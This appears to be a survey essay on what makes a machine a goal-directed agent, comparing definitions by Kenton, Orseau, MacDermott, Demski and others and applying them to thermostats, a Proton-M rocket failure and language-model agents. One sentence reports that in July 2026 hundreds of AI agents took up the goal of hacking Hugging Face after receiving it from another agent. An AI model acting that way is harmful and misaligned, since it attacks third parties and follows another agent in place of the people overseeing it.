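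Retargetability therefore separates both machines from the ball. It also helps distinguish a torpedo with a seeker from Richard Taylor's torpedo on a cable, which could not be done by pushing them sideways. A small change to the seeker's electronics can send its torpedo toward a different ship, while the cabled torpedo goes wherever the cable pulls it. But making this change requires opening the torpedo, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to avoid.

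Robustness is not a good guide to intelligence. A tree can grow back after someone cuts it down at the base of its trunk, and Flint knew of no machine that could recover from comparable damage, but few people would conclude that trees are more intelligent than chess programs. Flint also classes a neural network that identifies faces in images as AI, although it is not an optimising system, so he clearly did not intend his definition of an optimising system to mark the boundary of AI.

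A reviewer of the essay argued that agency is optimisation plus learning, and that Flint's definition leaves out the learning. An agent can steer any of a class of worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If optimisation alone were enough for agency, an account of AI risk would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The reviewer also pointed out that Flint's clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a push will, by definition, reach its target. Since a push changes only the state of the world, a judge testing for learning has to change how the world works.

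### Giving the same actions different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system may meet. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

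Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 percent of the time, the two numbers swap, and the mouse should head left in order to end up on the right. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left also swaps them. If both things change, heading right is best again.

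Further changes of this kind can identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer has any effect, that choice should also stop responding to where the cheese is. If it kept responding, something other than the result would be causing the response.

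Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, but the proof assumes that agents make the best possible choice after every change. Real animals and machines do not, so a system that fails the test may be an agent that chooses badly. The system also needs a way to learn about the change, such as many trials on the new ice, so a judge learns very little from watching a single run.

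Applied to a thermostat, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Someone sets the thermostat to 68°F, and it runs the furnace as usual.
2. A technician replaces the furnace with a cooler that runs off the same switch.
3. The room drops to 66°F. The thermostat switches the cooler on, and the room gets colder.
4. The temperature falls to 60°F and then to 55°F, and the thermostat leaves the cooler on.

The thermostat still switches on when the room is cold, although the opposite rule would now work better. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that it is not an agent. Its thermometer registers the falling temperature, so it doesn't lack information, but nothing in it compares what it did with what happened next.

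If the system includes the thermostat's design process, it does count as an agent. Had the designers known that the thermostat would control a cooler, they would probably have made it switch on when the room was too warm, so the combined system would have adopted a different policy. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. They count the training process as an agent because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but the trained policy usually isn't one because it stops changing when training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

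These verdicts are compatible because they are about different systems. But including the designers makes the test much too easy. A hammer's makers would have shaped it differently if nails worked differently, and gunners who knew that the air had become thicker would have aimed the shell higher. Only things that nobody designed, like the rock in the pipe, would fail. Comparing a thermostat with a rocket therefore requires leaving the designers out.

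### The Proton-M crash of 2013

A Russian rocket failed in a similar way to the thermostat with the cooler. On 2 July 2013, a Proton-M carrying three navigation satellites lifted off from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, swung from side to side and crashed about 32 seconds later. Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013) reports the official finding that the manufacturer, Khrunichev, had made an error when installing three sensors that measure how fast the rocket turns about its yaw axis. The checks before launch could not detect the error. *Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* (Zak, 2013) adds that all three sensors were 180 degrees from their correct direction.

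Advanced Television's *Russia denies rocket crash cause* (2013) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin called this explanation a "red herring", saying the devices' colour-coding and different lengths made wrong installation impossible. But Zak reports that investigators managed to force the sensors into the wrong position, and that the resulting damage almost exactly matched that on the recovered hardware. The colour-coded cables still fitted their correct sockets. Two years later, Russia's Investigative Committee also blamed upside-down sensors, according to Space Daily's *Upside Down Inverted Velocity Sensors Caused Proton M Failure in 2013* (2015).

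Strictly speaking, the error reversed the controller's measurements and not the effects of its actions, but both kinds of reversal can turn a correction into a further push the wrong way. Suppose a simplified controller pushes against the rocket's tilt, θ, and also against its rate of turn, θ′, which damps the swings. The rate of turn then changes by

θ″ = −θ − 0.2θ′

and each full swing is about half the size of the one before. Reversed rate sensors change −0.2θ′ to +0.2θ′, and each swing is nearly twice the size of the one before. If someone reversed the steering of the engines instead, both terms would change sign, and the rocket would topple without swinging back, its tilt soon tripling every second.

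The Proton's engines reached their maximum steering angle of 7.5 degrees less than eight seconds after liftoff. Five seconds later, the control system signalled that the rocket had exceeded its largest permitted angle. By the 18th second, the steering mechanisms could no longer keep up with commands to swing the engines from one side to the other several times a second. The system guarded against faulty sensors by comparing three channels and going with the majority, but this didn't help because all three were wrong in the same way.

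James cites the German writer Liebmann on failures like this. Liebmann says that a broken machine gives wrong results with the same necessity as a working machine gives right ones, whereas a person who says that twice four is two notices the mistake. Feedback controllers are a partial exception, since they detect errors in what they control. The Proton still fits Liebmann's description, because the error was in the controller's own equipment.

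As with the thermostat, this case gets two verdicts. The controller applied the same rule until the crash, but the organisation behind the rocket adapted afterwards. Investigators checked other assembled Protons for the same error, and the commission's chairman, Aleksandr Lopatin, promised photo and video records of the whole assembly process.

### How far adaptive control passes

Engineers can build controllers that pass a version of this test. An adaptive controller measures how the thing it controls responds to its commands and adjusts its rule to match. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from its planned path, and each command u moves it by b × u metres. The designers expected b to be 1, but someone has reversed the steering, so b is −1. If a fixed controller uses the rule u = −0.5x, a vehicle that starts 10 metres from the path moves to 15, then 22.5, then 33.75 metres away.

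An adaptive controller could use the rule u = −0.5x/e, where e is its current estimate of b. It also starts with an estimate of 1, so its first command moves the vehicle from 10 metres to 15. It then divides the change in position, 5, by that command, −5, to get a new estimate of −1. Its next three commands bring the vehicle to 7.5, 3.75 and 1.9 metres. The controller has changed how it acts because its actions had new effects, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

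The controller passes only for changes its designers allowed for. They knew b might vary, so they included a way to estimate it. If the commands moved the vehicle up and down instead of sideways, no estimate of b would help. The controller also has to make an error before it can correct its estimate, and the first error may destroy a rocket that is just above its pad.

Small commands also make the estimate of b unreliable. When the vehicle is almost on its path, a command might be only 0.01. If a gust adds 0.05 metres during that step, the vehicle moves 0.04 metres in total, and the controller estimates b as 4, which has the wrong sign. Averaging over many steps makes such mistakes rarer, but the controller then takes longer to detect a real reversal.

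The adaptive controller computes each command from the vehicle's last two positions and its own last command, using a formula that never changes. One could therefore object that it is just another fixed rule. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to (quoted in Abel, Barreto and colleagues, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, 2025). A thermostat adapts to the weather but not to a reversed furnace, while the vehicle's controller also adapts to reversed steering.

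The same answer applies to a language-model agent. Its input includes a record of what it has done and what happened. If a command has the opposite of its usual effect, the agent can often see this in the output and try something else, even if no engineer anticipated the change. It can do this even though its network usually stays fixed during a task, which may make it look like one of the trained policies that Kenton and colleagues exclude.

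The table gives examples of both experiments for the six systems. It assumes that the rocket and the missile have fixed guidance laws.

| System | Disturbance it recovers from | Obstacle that stops it | Result if its actions work differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | None | Anything in its path | Not applicable, since it takes no actions |
| Thermostat | An open window | A furnace with no fuel | With a cooler on its switch, it makes a cold room colder |
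| Landing rocket | A gust of wind | A tower that is not in its data | With reversed steering, it turns away from the pad |
| Homing missile | A turn by its target | A hill in between | With reversed steering, it turns away from the target |
| Chess program | An unexpected reply | A position with no way to win | If the pieces move differently, it plans by the old rules until a programmer updates them |
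| Language-model agent | Someone else's edit to a file | A password it does not have | If a command does the opposite, it can often notice and try another |

Only the language-model agent does well in the last column. An adaptive rocket would do better there than a fixed one, but only for the changes its engineers had listed.

### Whether the machine or its engineers do the steering

A machine that passes these tests can be doing the steering itself, even though engineers wrote its rule. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the program has to optimise every game individually, as Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The programmers did not know which positions would come up against Kasparov, and they could not have chosen the winning moves themselves because he was a far better player.

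One way to divide the credit is by when the information that decided the outcome became available. The gunners had all of it before they fired, so they get all the credit for a hit. The rocket's engineers wrote its guidance law without knowing what the wind would be on the day of a landing. They get the credit for a rule that works in many different winds, but the computer steered the landing using measurements that did not exist when they finished their work, so the steering is partly the machine's own.

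A thermostat also deserves some credit for steering on a night whose temperature nobody knew in advance, so that alone does not make a machine intelligent. Changing what the machine's actions do shows how much of the credit belongs to it. A thermostat can deal with a cold night by itself, but if its switch turns on a cooler instead of a heater, somebody else has to fix the problem.

### Is the distinction arbitrary?

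Kenton and colleagues got opposite verdicts on the thermostat by including or leaving out its designers. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They start from an earlier definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions:

- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
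- It is the source of its own actions.
- It has goals or norms that govern how it deals with its surroundings.
- It adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of those goals.

An observer has to make a choice before applying each condition, and Abel and colleagues call the set of these choices a reference frame. One observer may count a stick as part of the person using it to feel the way, and another may not. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is hardly the source of its own fall, but harder cases depend on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change. Abel and colleagues say that these choices are arbitrary, and that agency therefore exists only relative to a frame.

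The argument that agency is relative to a frame is convincing, but there are still facts about agency within each frame, as there are about speed. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and anyone can measure both. Once a judge has drawn the boundary around the thermostat and decided that a reversed heater counts as a test, the thermostat fails, whatever the judge would prefer. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency, and they leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work.

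An example from Kenton and colleagues also suggests that some frames are better than others. In a common type of reinforcement learning program, a critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. A model with all the variables contains two agents, a critic that aims for accurate predictions and an actor that aims for a high rating from the critic. A coarser model without the critic's variables contains one agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. But they reject a model that includes all the variables and treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward.

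The purpose of the judgement often settles the frame as well. Someone who wants to know whether a guidance computer is AI is asking about the computer, so its engineers belong outside the boundary. An accident investigator has good reason to include the engineers, because the useful fixes may be in the factory. Some comparisons hold in many frames. If an adaptive thermostat recovers from everything an ordinary one does, and also from a reversed heater, then it is at least as adaptive under any list of changes. A rocket and a tree can't be ranked this way, since each can recover from things that would destroy the other.

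The choice of which changes to count is the easiest part to abuse, because a judge can pick changes that make a rocket pass or fail. The best protection is to list the changes before the test, based on what the system is likely to encounter in use. For a rocket, the list would include wind, engine failure and reversed sensors.

A system's goals are harder to establish by experiment, since one can always say that it was aiming for whatever it did. Abel and colleagues give the example of a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. A more extreme case, from research on inferring goals from behaviour, is a goal that values every outcome equally. It is consistent with anything a system does, because no action could count as a mistake. No disturbance can rule out such a goal, so an observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. A common choice, which Abel and colleagues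 trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask how useful the goal is for explaining the system.

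## Comparing an explanation by goals with an explanation by mechanism

A predictable result is often a reason to credit whoever produced it with some skill. Yudkowsky gives the example of being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city by a friend who lives there. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. If the friend didn't know the way, their arrival would be uncertain too. People often refuse to call a landing rocket intelligent because its engineers know in advance what it will do, but this wrongly assumes that a predictable system can't be intelligent.

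Yudkowsky gets his prediction by assuming that the friend has a goal. A passenger who had taken the same trip every day for a year could list the turns from memory, without assuming a goal. The test in this section is therefore whether we can predict a system's behaviour better by assuming a goal than by describing its mechanism.

### Dennett's physical and intentional stances

Dennett calls prediction by goals the intentional stance and prediction by mechanism the physical stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) takes both from an essay he published in 2009. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do.

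A stone in flight follows a parabola. Newton's laws give this path directly, but assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes a parabola rather than some other path. The intentional stance works much better for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo includes a network that plays well even without looking ahead. A description of that network's mechanism is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas saying that it wants to win takes one short sentence.

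The thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. An observer can say that it turns on the furnace whenever the room is colder than the setting, or that it tries to keep the room close to the setting. Orseau and colleagues point out that these descriptions are about equally simple. They also predict the same behaviour, except when the switch runs a cooler instead of a furnace. In that case, only the description of the mechanism predicts that the thermostat will make a cold room colder.

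Which description is more useful also depends on what the observer is trying to do. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, as Matuschak reports in *Rich Sutton*, defines a goal-seeking system as one that is more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Someone living in the house does best to think of the thermostat as having a goal, while a technician repairing it needs to understand the mechanism. Sutton wanted this definition because he had adopted John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which can't be applied without a way to tell which systems have goals.

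Yudkowsky sets a stricter condition in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of everything it does afterwards. An observer needs some evidence to infer the goal and the power, so only predictions beyond that evidence count in the explanation's favor. The explanation must also do better than any description that doesn't mention goals. If a coin always comes up heads, for example, saying that it wants to doesn't improve the prediction. By this standard, goals are worth assuming when an observer can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final result, as with the drive to the airport.

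### Calculating which explanation is better

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons of different colours. A program uses the triangle's moves to compute the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. They define an agent as a system described by what it optimises, and a device as one described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

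1. The program considers every device that reacts only to its own last move and to the kind of square in front of it. These make up 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. The program also allows for devices that sometimes depart from their rule.
2. It considers four agents, one for each balloon. For each of them it works out the best moves from every square, and it assumes that the agent usually makes one of these but errs at some unknown rate.
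3. It averages the probability of the observed moves over all the devices, and does the same over all the agents. Such a weighted average is called a mixture.
4. It applies Bayes' rule. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, the probability of an agent is the agent mixture's figure divided by the sum of the two figures.

The device mixture gives a move a higher probability each time a triangle repeats it in the same situation. When a situation first comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time, that move's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. Suppose a triangle cycles through four situations, meeting each six times and always making the same move in each. The device mixture gives its 24 moves a combined probability of (1/84)⁴, or about one in 50 million. Blind guessing would give about one in 280 trillion.

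The agent mixture assigns higher probability to good routes. Suppose a triangle makes 15 moves toward a balloon, each the single best move available. An agent whose goal is that balloon has a 1/16 chance of making these moves, averaged over all possible error rates. The program gives each balloon a weight of 1/4, so the moves get a probability of at least 1/64.

Because these probabilities are tiny, Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, which are the probabilities' natural logarithms with the minus sign removed. A lower number means a better explanation.

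| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Raising e to that power gives odds of about 944 to 1 in favour of an agent, or a probability of 99.9 percent. An observer who initially thought devices were 100 times as common as agents would end up with odds of only 9.4 to 1.

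The method can favour one of two explanations even when both are bad. When the triangle moves at random, the program gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, but blind guessing would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

The figures also depend on the list of goals. No agent in the program has the goal of avoiding walls, so the wall-following triangle's score of 45.55 shows only that it was not heading for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. A longer list would allow for more kinds of agent but would also make each goal less likely at the start. With 1,000 equally likely goals instead of four, the odds for the magenta balloon would fall from 944:1 to about 4:1, assuming that none of the new goals explained the run as well.

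In another run, the triangle starts toward one balloon and then changes course for the green one. The device explanation scores 64.49, where lower is better. Explaining the triangle as an agent that can switch goals scores far better, at 30.30, but explaining it as an agent with a fixed goal scores worse, at 92.14. These are toy results from a simulated world with four possible goals and rules the program already knows, so a thermostat or rocket would need its own lists of devices and goals.

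### A shell, a rocket and a chess program

Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version of the method, which covers every rule and goal that a computer could represent and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its description. Nobody can do this calculation exactly, but we can still apply the reasoning informally.

For an unguided shell, the mechanism consists of a few laws of motion plus the shell's initial speed, its angle and the state of the air. The goal would be to hit the point that the gunners chose. On a calm day, both predict the same impact point. If a gust pushes the shell aside, the laws of motion predict the new impact point, while the goal predicts the wrong one. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested a subtler goal by asking whether the principle of least action was infinitely intelligent. Physicists can derive the paths of moving bodies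 from this principle, which says roughly that a body takes the path that minimises a certain quantity. Treating the principle as a preference adds no predictive power, because it gives the shell exactly the same path as Newton's laws.

When a gust hits a landing rocket, an observer who knows only that the rocket's goal is to reach its pad can still predict the landing site to within about 10 metres. For a fair comparison, a mechanical description must include the rocket's guidance law. A description that treats the rocket as a falling object gets the site badly wrong, but one that includes the guidance law predicts it as well as the goal does, and also predicts the path there. The guidance law takes much longer to state than a thermostat's rule, however, and simulating a flight with it also requires knowing the wind, the fuel load and the state of the engines. The goal is therefore the better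 explanation of where the rocket lands, though the mechanism better explains how it gets there.

Explaining by goals has a larger advantage for the chess program. No human can work out Stockfish's moves in their head, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as it does. But anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human opponent, whatever the opening. Knowing the goal lets an observer predict the result but very few of the moves, because finding the best move in chess is far harder than in a small grid. An observer with a second copy of Stockfish, on an identical computer with identical settings, could in principle predict the moves as well.

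| System | What its goal predicts | What its mechanism predicts | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | Impact on the gunners' target | A curve that depends on speed, angle and air | Mechanism |
| Thermostat | A room near the set temperature | Furnace on whenever the room is too cold | About equal |
| Landing rocket | A landing on the pad | The path, given the guidance law and the weather | Goal for the landing site, mechanism for the path |
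| Homing missile | A hit, even if the target turns | The turns, given the guidance law and the target's path | Goal for the result, mechanism for the turns |
| Chess program | A win | Every move, for someone who can run a copy | Goal for most observers |
| Language-model agent | A finished task | Its output, computed from billions of numbers | Goal |

The general method's answer can also depend on how it treats computing time. If the method ignores computing time, the description of an agent as a device is never much longer than its description as an agent, because a device can include a general planning program. This limits the advantage of the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalizing devices for their computing time but not agents for their planning. Everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length to compensate.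 This is reasonable, but the size of the extra penalty is a matter of judgement, and it could decide the result for a borderline case like the thermostat.

### Whether the answer depends on what the observer knows

The objection that a system seems to optimise less as an observer comes to understand it applies to goals as well. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader raised a version of Legg's point that some spaces are easier to search than others. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied by taking this kind of reasoning to an absurd conclusion. By then, a program could play provably correct checkers from the standard starting position, as deterministically as water runs downhill. If a problem needs no optimisation once someone has a reliable procedure for solving it, then playing checkers needs no optimisation either.

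Another reader answered that producing a known solution can still involve optimisation. A third gave the example of a program that finds the shortest way through a maze. It is simple and deterministic, but an observer can predict where it will end up more easily than which way it will turn at a given junction. A fourth asked where to draw the line between water flowing and neurons firing, since a smart enough mind would find people simple too. A later commenter, apparently Yudkowsky again, called the checkers program the most powerful optimiser possible for its game and said that its determinism was "entirely irrelevant".

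This reply seems right, but it doesn't fit easily with Yudkowsky's own condition. He accepts in the post that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance toward humans, because it could model their brains like the parts of a machine. Under that condition alone, such a mind would have no reason to describe people as pursuing goals. We can avoid this conclusion by separating whether a system steers from how an observer finds out that it does. The checkers program chooses moves that keep it from losing whatever its opponent does, and this stays true after someone has memorised every move and no longer needs to assume a goal to predict the game.

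Orseau and colleagues accept that their result depends on the observer. They call it a subjective probability and suggest that the starting weights could reflect an observer's background knowledge and limited computing power. As with the reference frames of Abel and colleagues, a judge can then state whose knowledge the verdict assumes. For a guidance computer, a sensible choice of observer would be someone who knows what the machine is for but doesn't have its code. Even a chess program may be classified as a device if the observer is the engineer who wrote its code.

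### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system's goal-directedness instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. They start with a possible goal and, for each level of success, find the most random behaviour that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence. They then take whichever of these behaviours predicts the system's real behaviour best, and the score is how much better it predicts than random guessing.

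In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. Using natural logarithms, its score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because that behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

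MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on policies they had computed themselves, rather than on trained models. The setting was a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent toward the cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when they enlarged it to two, three and four squares. The score mostly fell as the goal grew, because we learn less about a system from its success when more behaviours succeed.

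In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues deliberately made the policies err. With an error setting of 0.1 the score was only 2.4, and at 0.5 it was 0.2. The drop was probably so steep because, under the measure, a goal-directed system should avoid serious mistakes more carefully than minor ones, and these policies were just as likely to err next to the cliff as anywhere else. When a neural network searched for whichever goal fitted best, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9 respectively, so the policies looked much more goal-directed when the observer could choose the goal afterwards.

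The measure compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing, not with predictions based on a mechanism, so it leaves out half of Yudkowsky's condition. A thermostat that always switches correctly would score 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A chess program with 30 legal moves could score up to ln 30, or 3.4, but only because it has more options. The score also depends on which variables are chosen. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the highest possible score if its goal can be to do exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative.

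*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse that wants the black hole then behaves just like one that moves at random. This objection is weak if the measure is only meant to quantify evidence of a goal, because zero is the correct score when the behaviour provides none. Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for other food, but can always think of a more detailed goal that fits all the behaviour observed so far. They also add a second mouse that competes for the cheese. If the second mouse moves away, the first can't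 tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the computation needed to settle such questions grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

### Results for language models

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, although "goal" and "belief" still lack precise mathematical definitions. If an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. An agent's goal doesn't have to come from its operator. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face after getting it from another AI agent.

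A poor result can mean that a model lacks ability or that it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its abilities would give 18, and the model gets 17, it scores 2/3.

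The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, so a model had to measure a block several times to get a good estimate. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers the model would build with errors of that size and compared them with the towers it actually built. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

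Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models may also have had competing goals from training, such as finishing quickly, which would show up in the score as a lack of goal-directedness.

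This measure can't separate intelligent systems from simple ones, and Everitt and colleagues did not design it to. A thermostat uses its full capability to keep the room at the set temperature, so it would score 1, higher than most of the language models.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids. The share of its moves that were among the best available fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The assumption that the model pursues its goal therefore predicts most of its moves, though less well as the task gets harder.

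The model was also drawn to keys in a way that its instructions did not explain. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its bad moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

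Some bad moves may come from false beliefs rather than a lack of goals. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. But the reconstructed map explained all the moves taken together slightly less well than the real grid did, which weakens this evidence. The small network may also have reconstructed the model's map inaccurately.

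In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred the same model's preferences as well as its beliefs. They used 3,194 decisions in a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a door. For each decision, they calculated how much value the chosen move lost compared with the best move, given the model's inferred beliefs and preferences. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. But the inferred preferences correctly predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves without reasoning and 45.2 percent with it. Guessing among the four moves would get 25 percent. In a similar grid, Arghal and colleagues had found that 98.7 percent of the model's moves were among the best for the goal in its instructions. An observer who reads those instructions therefore seems to predict the model better than one who infers its preferences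 from its internal activity.

Okcu and colleagues also describe three failures in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it separately about the square ahead, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

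## Looking inside: fixed formula, planning by search, or trained network

The tests so far judge a system by its results, its recoveries or how well a goal predicts its behavior, but not by how it arrives at its commands. A homing missile may only multiply a few measurements together, while a chess program examines millions of positions before it moves. Many people would say this difference is why the chess program is AI and the missile is not.

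### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that "optimisation" covers two different things. A selection process can try many candidates, get a score for each and output the best. One example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate solution and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that make it worse. Bad candidates only use up computing time, because the final answer is all that matters. A control process gets one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try many flights at its target and keep the best. Each command also changes the situation in which the missile has to give the next one.

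This is why it is so hard to choose a baseline for a rocket or a missile. A selection process has an explicit list of candidates and their scores, so anyone can compare its output with a candidate picked at random. A missile has no list of candidates and may not contain any scores either.

Demski goes up a ladder of systems to ask where a control process becomes an agent:

- A bottle cap does its job well, but it has no meaningful sensors or actuators.
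- A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it is off. Real thermostats store their target, but a more complicated one could spread its corrections over many sensors and actuators, with no single place that holds the target.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, with no apparent target stored inside it.
- A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski thinks, without being sure, that it computes its commands from explicit formulas and does not search.
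- A chess program is a control process, since every move counts in the real game. But it chooses each move by selection, scoring a great many possibilities first.

According to Demski, the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a system can be good at searching but bad at controlling. If a chess program has the wrong position in memory, its search may find a move that is excellent for that position but loses the real game. Demski also thinks that systems start to resemble agents somewhere below the chess program, and the plant is a good reason to agree.

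He tried several ways of making the distinction exact, and none of them quite worked. One idea was that only selection has exact scores for its options. But chess programs only estimate how good a move is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another was that earlier choices in a selection process don't affect later options. But someone choosing between slot machines with fixed odds has a control problem because every pull costs money, even though the machines never change. The best candidate was that only the final result of a selection process matters. But natural selection, a clear case of selection, has no final result, and every generation has to survive.

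Demski came to doubt that the distinction classifies objects at all, though he described himself as still somewhat confused. It may instead classify ways of analyzing them, since one can study a chess program either by how it does against a human or by how its search ranks moves. Even if he is right, one can still ask whether a particular machine runs a search while it is working.

### Bottle caps and livers

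*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. Demski wrote partly in reply to this paper, because its definition leaves out plants and everything else that steers without searching.

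Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits Demski for it. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system. Far more water stays in a bottle with a cap on, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose.

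One could reply that the cap already fails Yudkowsky's condition, because "rigid object" is a simpler description than any goal. So Filan added the example of his liver, which is hard to describe simply. His bank balance is much higher than it would be without his liver, because he couldn't earn any money without it, but his liver isn't maximising his bank balance. He concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. Ideally, someone could tell whether a program optimises by reading its code, without running it. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no such definition.

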